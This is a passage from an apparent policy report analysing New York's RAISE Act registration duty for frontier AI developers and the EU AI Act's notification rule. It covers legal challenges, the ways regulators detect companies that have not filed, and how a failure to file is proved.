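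DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Journalists, customers and rivals can then see from the list which companies are absent, but not whether an absent company is breaking the law or is below the thresholds. The law keeps the contacts' details out of the published list but does not mention the owners, so DIGIT could read it as allowing publication of the owners' names.

### The portal

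To file, a company must set up access to the portal, confirm that the filer is authorized to act for the developer, and submit the required information, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Confirming the filer's authority makes it harder for the company to disown a statement later as a junior employee's work.

The same office receives the other reports the act requires. Large developers must send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 is due by 30 April. According to DIGIT's page, telling the police about an imminent danger within 24 hours does not replace the 72-hour incident report to the state, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

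The state has not said how it will act against companies that fail to register, and a spokesperson declined to give details when the portal opened, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. DIGIT was still small. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the act.

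### How the European filing differs

The EU's notification is about a model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, which in practice means the provider's estimate of training compute. The AI Office therefore learns the fact that triggers the duty, whereas DIGIT would have to request it separately. Article 52 doesn't require the provider to disclose who owns it.

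Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its main obligations, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and give the AI Office the information it needs on a reasoned request. The AI Office may deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

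A representative is more useful to a regulator than New York's contact person because it has duties of its own. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Such a resignation could alert the AI Office to a model it had never heard of. But Article 54 does not include notification among the obligations a representative must check, so a representative could overlook a missing notice. A provider may also have to notify before training begins but needs a representative only before release, so the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to write to for months.

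### Compelled speech

No court has ruled on section 1428, which is not yet in force. The objections to New York's register rest on extending or distinguishing court decisions about other disclosure and registration laws.

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, invoked the amendment in April 2026 when it sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI argues that the law's disclosure requirements compel speech, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

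The outcome of such claims has depended largely on what the company must disclose. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the rule serves a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court for the western states was stricter in 2024 about two Californian laws that required companies to make judgements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that a law making social networks report how they define and police hate speech was probably unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held the same about a rule making online services assess how their designs might harm children.

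Section 1428 requires names, addresses and owners, which are facts, so it is much closer to the rule in *Zauderer*. That case concerned advertising rather than filings with a regulator, but the difference probably helps the state. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a speech challenge to a rule making investment managers report their holdings, partly because the agency was the only audience. New York's requirement that developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a speech challenge, because it makes them state opinions about danger. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the register in place.

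Developers can make the more ambitious argument that a filing requirement forces them to register before they may speak. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court sided with a union leader whom Texas had punished for addressing a meeting and recruiting members without registering first. If a model's answers are its developer's speech, a ban on deploying the model without a filing looks similar. Courts have not settled whether those answers are the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if developers won on that point, a registration duty could still be constitutional. Lobbying is plainly speech, and the Supreme Court upheld a registration duty for paid lobbyists in *United States v. Harriss* (1954).

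### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. xAI argues that Colorado's law violates this limit by regulating conduct outside the state, since it covers any system that affects even one Colorado resident, and by imposing burdens that outweigh its benefits.

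In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened the first argument by refusing to strike down a California law on pork sales merely because it changed how farmers in other states worked. The second argument depends on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats local and outside companies alike stands unless its burden is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A short form every two years is a light burden for a company with $500 million in revenue.

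Older decisions about registration are more helpful to developers. In *International Textbook Co. v. Pigg* (1910), the Court held that Kansas could not require a Pennsylvania correspondence school to file a statement with the state before dealing with Kansas students by mail. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), it held that Mississippi could not close its courts to an unregistered Tennessee merchant whose purchases were part of interstate trade. But in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Sav-On-Drugs* (1961), it let New Jersey require an out-of-state drug company with an office and staff in New Jersey to register.

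A laboratory with engineers in Manhattan would probably lose because it resembles Eli Lilly, while one that only sells access over the internet from California has a better case because it resembles the correspondence school. New York would reply, probably successfully under *Pike*, that those older laws singled out corporations from other states, whereas section 1428 applies equally to developers based in New York and addresses a danger to residents.

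### Federal law and the December 2025 order

Federal law displaces state law if Congress has passed a statute to that effect, or if an agency has made such a rule within powers that Congress gave it. Congress has passed no statute on registers of AI developers. The objection that federal law displaces state registers therefore relies mostly on an executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025.

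The order led the Justice Department to create a task force in January 2026 whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force will argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal.

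The order does not by itself change New York's law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration is trying to achieve through litigation what Congress did by statute for airlines and vehicle emissions, and that creating the task force does not itself displace state law. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) supports that view, because the Supreme Court held there that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure without authority from Congress.

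One part of the order comes closer to section 1428 by directing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An FCC rule would raise a more serious question than the order does, but no statute clearly gives the commission the authority it would need over AI developers. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court held that the commission could not override state law in an area that Congress had left to the states.

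The Colorado case is the first test of the administration's approach. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit on 24 April 2026 and argued that Colorado's law denies equal protection because it makes companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). The court let the department join without ruling on whether the law is valid. The equal protection argument does not obviously apply to a form about names and owners. xAI's arguments about speech and commerce could also be made against New York's requirement, but that requirement imposes a much lighter duty.

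The order has not deterred state legislatures, which were passing more AI laws six months later, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, more than two months after the task force began. A developer that hopes for a federal challenge to the act must still register by 1 January unless a court suspends the duty.

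### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that this privilege was a complete defence to a charge of possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The law at the time required registration mainly from people who had obtained such weapons illegally, so registering amounted to confessing. Congress rewrote the law so that the lawful maker or seller registers the weapon, and the Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

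Frontier developers can't use this defence, because the Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have the privilege against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps a company's records can't refuse to hand them over because doing so would be personally incriminating. *Haynes* also involved different facts, since training a large model is lawful and a company does not admit to a crime by stating what it owns. A company that registers three months late reveals that it operated unregistered, but the penalty is civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Court refused to apply the privilege to a civil penalty for an oil spill that the operator had been required to report.

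European law gives companies somewhat more protection. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission cannot force a company to give answers that admit an infringement, though it can demand facts and documents. An estimate of training compute is a fact, so this rule is unlikely to excuse a provider from notifying.

### Trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that makes a company hand them over and then publishes them may owe compensation. A company that submits data knowing the agency may publish it has a much weaker claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

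Section 1428 requires nothing comparable to a recipe. Investors' names are hardly trade secrets, though a private company may prefer to keep them confidential. Trade secrets would become an issue if DIGIT used its power to demand "all the information required by the office" to add training compute or planned models to the form, because the act's confidentiality rules don't clearly cover such additions. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the right to redact trade secrets applies to the safety documents that developers publish, and the exemption from public-records requests covers only incident reports and reports on risk from internal use. A developer would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets in the state's Freedom of Information Law, which may require it to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive injury. DIGIT could avoid most of these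 disputes by keeping technical details off the form and requesting them separately when it has reason to doubt whether a company is covered.

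## How regulators find developers that have not filed

A register lists only the companies that have filed. To find companies that haven't, the regulator needs a second list of companies or models, from a source those companies don't control, and must then look into each name that appears only on that list. A company found this way may have no duty to file, because it is below the threshold or outside the territory, and the regulator will often have to send a request for information to find out.

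### What data-broker registers show

The best evidence on companies that have not registered concerns data brokers, which collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont all require brokers to register, under similar definitions, so anyone can compare the four states' lists.

In early April 2025, the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, copied the state registers of data brokers, including an older one that California's Attorney General used to keep. They matched companies by name, email address and web domain, and found 750 separate brokers. The counts below come from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps*, a letter to California's regulators, and its *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering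 with States?* (both 2025).

| State | Brokers on the register | Brokers registered elsewhere or earlier but not found there |
|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 |
| Vermont (current and expired entries) | 441 | 309 |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 |
| Texas | 226 | 524 |

The last column is 750 minus the number on the register. It overstates the number of lawbreakers because it includes companies that registered in Vermont years ago and have since left the business. It also includes companies that have no duty to register in the other states. For example, a broker that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California, and Vermont's law covers some credit and financial companies that the other states exempt. But the comparison also leaves out every broker that has never registered anywhere, and those may be the worst offenders. Regulators can therefore use it to identify companies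 worth asking, but not to calculate a rate of non-compliance.

Some of those leads were good. The 291 names sent to California include Cybba, which had registered in Vermont and on California's older register. California later fined it $52,400, according to *CalPrivacy Fines SalesIntel $36,400 as California's Data Broker Enforcement Blitz Accelerates*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. The list also includes the name Rickenbacher. Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations* reports that Rickenbacher Data, which trades as Datamasters, agreed in January 2026 to pay the $45,000. The state may have found both companies without the list, because its own investigation had begun eight months before the letter.

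The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) started that sweep in October 2024 and set up a "strike force" on data brokers in November 2025. It had brought nine actions for failure to register by January 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026). By September, CalPrivacy (2026) counted more than a dozen. That is a small number compared with 291 leads and nearly two years of work, even if many of the leads were false. Comparing lists takes little work, but someone then has to establish what each company did and whether the law covered it.

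The fines have also been modest. SalesIntel, a Virginia broker, paid $36,400, or 182 days at the statutory $200 a day. A Nevada marketing firm paid $56,600 in fines and overdue fees (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency fines marketing firm*, 2025). The largest of the three penalties announced in August and September 2026 was $116,490, against LocateSmarter (Rutan & Tucker, *California Data Broker Developments*). Several of the companies operated openly. SalesIntel advertised more than 200 million professional contacts, and one of the January 2026 cases involved S&P Global, a large financial-data company.

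California's register grew by about 18 per cent during the sweeps, from 459 brokers in April 2025 to 522 in June and at least 540 in December. The December figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Big Data Broker Fines Coming, CalPrivacy Warns* (2025). (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse put the rise by June at nearly 100, which does not fit its own April count.) Fear of fines probably explains some of the growth, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other possible causes. Registration is annual, late filers join throughout the year, and California was preparing a service that lets residents ask every registered broker to delete their data.

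A regulator should find it easier to list the likely frontier AI developers than the likely data brokers, because only a handful of companies can pay for a frontier training run, while there are hundreds of brokers, many of them small and obscure. But a broker's sales pages usually show that it is a broker, whereas a developer's website seldom shows whether a model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

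### Public releases and estimates of compute

Most frontier developers announce their models because they want customers. New York's act, according to the State Senate's text, also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to post a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A company that posts one in effect concedes that it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so DIGIT only has to check its revenue. However, the report need not state the compute used, and a company that overlooks the register may also overlook the report.

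A model's release also comes long after the notice is due. In the example of the model trained from April 2027, the notice to the Commission was due on 15 March and training ended on 22 September. Even if the company released the model that day, the missing notice would be 191 days overdue.

If a developer publishes enough technical detail, anyone can calculate the compute. Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

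6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and well under New York's. When a developer withholds these figures, outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently. If it cannot, it may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This comparison can overestimate the compute of a distilled model, which performs as if it had used more than it did.

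Epoch AI grades its estimates by their likely error. Its 90 per cent range runs from a third of the estimate to three times it for a "confident" entry, extends to a factor of ten either way for a "likely" one, and to a factor of about 30 for a "speculative" one. For a model that Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the ranges are:

| Grade | Low end | High end | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (New York)? |
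|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Very probably | Unclear |
| Likely | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | Probably | Unclear |
| Speculative | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | Unclear | Unclear |

Even a "confident" estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^26 operations for its whole range to lie above New York's threshold. Such estimates justify asking a company about its compute but are rarely precise enough to support an accusation.

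Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, formally alert the office when it suspects that a model meets the test for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model even if the provider never notifies the Commission.

### Money, chips and electricity

DIGIT can find a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but most private American companies don't publish accounts. When they raise money from investors, they usually file a short notice, Form D, with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company may decline to give its revenue on the form, and the highest band it can select is "over $100,000,000", so the form can't show whether revenue passed $500 million.

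Funding announcements are more useful for showing which companies could afford a large run. The run in the example used 20,000 chips for 174 days, or about 83.5 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $209 million. A start-up would normally have to raise this from investors, some of whom would tell others. A bank or an oil company could pay for the run from its ordinary budget without telling anyone outside the company.

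Records of chip sales have similar limits. Nvidia discloses in its accounts how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers but does not name them. The Commerce Department receives applications to export advanced chips to controlled destinations, but American companies need no licence to buy them at home. Buyers also resell chips, rent them out and sometimes smuggle them. A purchase record shows only that the buyer could train a large model.

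Satellite images can reveal the biggest data centres. Epoch AI combines the images with building permits and company statements, and estimates a site's power from visible cooling equipment. The method is weakest for sites of moderate size. A chip of the H100 generation needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 20,000 of them draw about 28 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. A one-gigawatt site is easy to spot, but its use is hard to determine. It could hold about 700,000 such chips, which would perform 10^26 operations in four days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Satellite images would not show whether the owner had used those four days to train a model or to serve customers.

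### Cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose billing records show who paid, for how many chips and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep such records and help governments check what their largest customers are doing.

The records would give an upper limit on compute. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 83.5 million chip-hours allow at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure in the example was 1.2 × 10^26, because the company achieved only 40 per cent of peak speed. A customer that used the same chips to answer its users' questions would have a similar bill without having done a training run. A developer could also pre-train with one cloud company and do its reinforcement learning with another, so that neither saw the total. Several of the largest developers own their data centres,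 so no cloud company would have a record to share.

The US government has tried to require some of these records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement drew on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The department appears never to have finalised the rule. Even if it did, the rule would cover only foreign customers, so it would not help DIGIT find an American laboratory that rents its chips.

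### Other jurisdictions' lists

For AI developers, comparing registers would work best between New York and California. California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer the same way New York's act does. California keeps no register, but it requires these companies to publish a safety framework. A company that has published one but is missing from New York's list must explain only why its models have no connection with New York.

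New York's register is more useful to the Commission for finding missing filings than the Commission's list is to DIGIT. Any model that puts a company on New York's register is also above Europe's lower threshold, so if the company sells it in the EU, the Commission should have a notice. There are few exceptions, mainly older models that have until August 2027. But a model on the Commission's list may have used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider may have little revenue. The list would show DIGIT that the provider trains large models, but DIGIT would still have to check both of New York's thresholds.

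China's Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed its filing process. These lists could help a Western regulator identify Chinese companies to look into, but they don't include training compute.

All of these comparisons share the weakness of the data-broker study. A developer that has filed nowhere appears on none of the lists.

### Employees, customers and the public

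Employees can know about a training run that leaves no public trace. New York publishes a list of registered developers, so an engineer who knows that their company trains frontier models can check whether it has registered. Few engineers know a run's total compute, but a regulator only needs enough information to know what to ask the company.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people who work in AI to report dangerous or unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so anonymously through her office's whistleblower portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the appeal is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and names no company. The appeal came before the duty to register took effect, so tips about missing disclosure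 statements cannot matter until January.

DIGIT's own channel for the public is narrower. The act requires it to accept reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, but does not mention reports of unregistered companies. DIGIT could still consider a letter about such a company, but adding a box for these reports to the form would be simpler.

The RAISE Act does not forbid retaliation against employees who report a breach, although an earlier version did (Whistleblower Network News, *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Workers in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced by FindLaw, which protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law. This covers reports of a failure to register, even if the failure endangers nobody. A worker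 who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and may win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages.

Section 740 requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to correct the breach, before they go to a public body. This could defeat the purpose of a secret tip. The law excuses employees who reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing, or that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment. The requirement does less harm for a duty to register than it would in a fraud case, because a warned company can fix the problem by filing, which is what the state wants. However, DIGIT may then never learn how long the company operated unregistered.

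Many of the engineers at companies New York wants to register are in California, and it is uncertain whether section 740 would protect them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law imperfect but the "high-water mark" among the states.

A reward might persuade more people to come forward. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the New York City Council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Under DIGIT's penalty of $1,000 a day, that share would be small. A laboratory unregistered for 200 days would owe $200,000, and a whistleblower who received 30 per cent, the most the SEC pays, would get $60,000. An engineer at a frontier laboratory might have far more than that at stake in unsold company stock.

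The EU opened a channel for insiders at the end of November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, and the AI Office can send the source further questions through a secure inbox. These questions matter when a provider has not filed a notice, because the first tip will seldom contain a usable figure for compute.

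During the first eight months of the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool, the law did not protect people who used it from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning about this and its statement that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026. The directive lets workers go straight to the authority without telling their employer first. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had other reasons. But the protection operates through the laws of the member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would have trouble using it.

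The AI Office's two other channels are poorly suited to reporting missing notices. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, is for companies that build products on someone else's model. It covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. Such a company could still draw attention to an unnotified model by complaining that its provider has no authorised representative or has not assessed the model's risks. The general complaint tool is open to anyone but covers only AI systems, meaning finished products and not the models inside them.

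| Channel | Who may use it | Does it cover a missing filing? | Anonymous? | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Attorney General's portal | Workers with inside knowledge | Yes, as a breach of state law | Yes | Section 740 of the Labor Law |
| DIGIT's public reports | Anyone | No, only critical safety incidents | The act doesn't specify | Section 740, for employees |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the provider | Yes | Yes | Whistleblower Directive, since 2 August 2026 |
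| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies building on the model | Only indirectly | No | None of its own; confidential handling |
| AI Office complaint tool | Anyone | No | No | None of its own; confidential handling |

The public rarely knows about training runs but can check published entries. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) invites consumers to report errors in the data broker register, where a broker can owe $200 for each day its information is incorrect. New Yorkers could also report errors in DIGIT's list, though it will contain much less for them to check.

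### Combining the channels

If three channels independently have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of finding a developer that has not filed, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 0.72.

Independence is doubtful, because one fact about a company can blind several channels at once. A laboratory that releases nothing also gives Epoch AI nothing to measure and journalists little to write about. Imagine that half of non-filers are open about their work and half are secretive:

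| Type of company | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.965 |
| Secretive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.618 |

The three averages are the same as before, but the combined probability of detection falls from 0.72 to about 0.62. Nearly all the companies that escape detection are secretive, so the regulator would gain little from a fourth way of reading public announcements. If it added an employee channel that found 30 per cent of the secretive companies, their chance of detection would rise from 27 to 49 per cent. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. The chance of detection matters later in this report because the penalty needed to deter a company depends on it.

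Regulators can also use the overlap between channels to estimate how many developers all of them have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If public releases identify 12 developers, power records identify 8, and 6 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16. The two lists together name 14, so about two developers have been missed. The calculation again assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a developer found through one is no more or less likely to be found through the other. If both channels tend to identify the same well-known companies, the true number of missed developers is higher.

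### Which developers are hard to find

A regulator can easily find a well-known laboratory that sells its models. DIGIT can tell on the first working day of January if such a company is missing from New York's list. A missing European notice is harder to spot, even when the company is well known, because each notice concerns one model and may be due before training begins.

A start-up may train a model in secret for a year before it announces anything, and outsiders will at most see its fundraising, recruitment and demand for chips. During that time, its revenue will often be too low for New York to require a filing, unless a large company controls it. Even then, the training run is unlikely to appear in that company's accounts.

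Models that a company uses only internally can go unnoticed for longer. An established laboratory that does not release its newest model is already on New York's register and needs no second entry. A company that has never released a model is harder to find. For example, an investment firm with $5 billion in revenue might train a model for its own trading. The firm must register if the model is general enough to count as a foundation model and passes 10^26 operations. DIGIT would probably have to learn of the model from an employee or a supplier of chips or computing, because there would be no release, transparency report or new investors to reveal it.

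Some foreign developers publish more technical detail than their American competitors, which makes their compute easy to estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. DIGIT can test whether a foreign company's chatbot is available in New York by opening an account there. It will have much more difficulty learning the revenue of a private group abroad, or hearing from employees whom New York's labour law may not protect.

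## How a failure to file is proved

Leaving aside state of mind, a regulator that wants to penalise a company for failing to file must prove that the law covered the company, that the duty had arisen by a particular date, that the company's activity had the required link with the territory, and that the company made no adequate filing.

### The evidence and who holds it

The RAISE Act does not specify who bears the burden of proof in a hearing before DIGIT. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act places it on the party that started the proceeding unless another statute provides otherwise, so DIGIT bears it. In a civil suit, the Attorney General bears it. A developer that relies on an exception normally has to prove that it qualifies. For example, the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI.

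| What DIGIT must show | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's compute exceeds 10^26 operations, or the developer intends it to | Training logs, chip invoices, compute budgets | Developer, cloud company |
| The group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | Accounts, share registers, shareholder agreements | Developer, affiliates, auditors |
| The duty had arisen by a given date | Board papers, start times of training jobs | Developer, cloud company |
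| The activity took place at least partly in New York | Payroll, engineers' access records, customer invoices | Developer, customers |
| The company made no adequate filing | The register, portal logs, letters | DIGIT |

Chip invoices, like cloud billing records, give only an upper limit on compute. For the 20,000-chip, 174-day run described earlier, that limit is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so DIGIT would have to prove that the chips averaged more than a third of their peak speed. DIGIT could settle this with training logs. Without them, it would first have to show that the chips were used for training. It could then cite the 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and argue that a similar run probably matched that.

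A planning document may be better evidence than a log because, once training has begun, the duty depends on what the developer intends. A board paper approving a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, together with a record of the first day's training, shows that the model is large enough for the duty to apply and when the duty began. DIGIT would not have to wait for the run to finish. If the board approved only a budget, an expert would have to estimate how much compute it was meant to buy.

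DIGIT must prove the link with New York for the whole penalty period, because the penalty grows by the day. If an official opens an account in Manhattan and uses the model, that proves the model was available there on that day. Two such checks a month apart suggest it was also available on the days between, which customer invoices could confirm. For a model still in training, DIGIT would need payroll and access records showing that engineers in New York worked on it.

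A missing filing is the easiest part to prove. New York's rules of evidence let the official who keeps a public record certify that a diligent search found no entry, and a court accepts the certificate unless the other side rebuts it. A company that did file can produce the portal's receipt.

Regulators can strengthen this proof by writing to the company. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how the government built its criminal case against Eklund, who had not registered for the military draft. He received one letter and did not register. In October 1981 a prosecutor sent another with a card to return, and in August 1982 an FBI agent brought a third request and a registration form to his home. Each unanswered request established a date on which he was still unregistered. In a civil case, similar letters would help DIGIT count the days a company had gone without filing.

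In the EU, the Commission does not need to prove revenue, but it may struggle to prove when the provider learned that its model would pass the compute threshold, and therefore when the two-week notification period began. The best evidence is the provider's own advance estimate of compute. If the provider made none, the Commission would have to reconstruct the date from training plans and chip reservations.

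### New York's penalty provision, element by element

Section 1428(5), in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets DIGIT impose the daily penalty, after notice and a hearing, if:

1. "any person"
2. "develops, deploys, or operates"
3. "a large frontier model"
4. "in part in New York state"
5. without a current disclosure on file "as required by this section".

The words "any person" are broader than the ban in section 1428(1), which applies to large frontier developers. Although the words alone would cover a bank that runs another company's open model on its own servers, the bank has no duty to file, so no disclosure is missing "as required by this section". The broader wording could matter within a corporate group. If a parent company trains a model and its subsidiary sells access in New York, DIGIT could argue that the subsidiary is a person deploying the model without the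 disclosure that the parent owed.

A developer that sells access to its model clearly deploys it. One that uses an unreleased model to write its own software probably operates it, since the undefined word "operate" would otherwise add little to "deploy".

The phrase "large frontier model" is a drafting problem because none of the article's ten sections, as listed by the New York State Senate, defines it. The bill does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", so the phrase could mean any frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, or only frontier models above some greater size. The article gives no such size, so under the narrower reading a developer could argue that it had no way to know whether the penalty applied. This is a serious argument because courts tend to read penalties narrowly.

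DIGIT should still win. The words "as required by this section" refer back to the ban, which covers every frontier model that a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates in the state. It would be odd for the legislature to ban unregistered work on all these models and penalise it for only some of them, without saying which ones. DIGIT could adopt this reading in a regulation before its first case, and the legislature could fix the problem by deleting the word "large". If a court rejected DIGIT's reading, the ban would stand but DIGIT could not enforce it with the daily penalty.

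The territorial wording has a smaller flaw. The ban covers work done "in whole or in part" in New York, while the penalty covers only work done "in part" there. A developer whose engineers, servers and customers were all in New York could claim that the penalty did not apply to it. A court would almost certainly reject this claim, because work done wholly in the state necessarily includes work done partly there.

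The Attorney General may have a separate case under section 1427, which covers a failure to "transmit a compliant document". A developer could argue that section 1427 does not cover the statement, because section 1428 deliberately uses "filed" where the section on quarterly risk summaries uses "transmit". The Attorney General has the better argument, since sending a statement through a portal is transmitting it in the ordinary sense, and the penalties in section 1428(5) are in addition to any others under the article.

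### Late, incomplete and false filings

A late filing stops the daily penalty from growing but does not cancel what has already built up. DIGIT "may" impose the penalty, so it could overlook a short delay, but Section 1428 does not give late filers a right to leniency.

Incomplete filings are harder to classify. If a company leaves out an investor who owns 7 per cent, DIGIT could say that no disclosure is on file "as required by this section" and keep counting days. The company could reply that it did file, and that the penalty paragraph mentions only failing to file and failing to correct false information. DIGIT's case is stronger if the missing item is one the statute lists, such as an owner, than if it is a postcode. The portal can reject a form with a blank field, but it can't detect an omitted investor.

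To prove that a filing is false, DIGIT must prove what was true, for example by comparing the statement with the company's share register. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the company "fails to correct" the information. The act does not specify whether the count starts when the company files or when it learns of the error. The later date is the more natural reading, because a company can hardly fail to correct an error it does not know about, but it would reduce the penalty for a company that never checked its statement.

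If a statement was accurate when filed but is now outdated, DIGIT would have to rely on the requirement that the statement be "current", and prove when the facts changed and that the change was material.

A company that has not paid its assessment owes an amount equal to the assessment, without an added $1,000 a day, even though section 1428(1) also bars it from operating until it has paid.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider that names its model on time but gives no compute estimate or other proof that the model meets the condition has not given proper notice. To prove that an estimate is false, the Commission would need the underlying records.

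### When a failure to file continues

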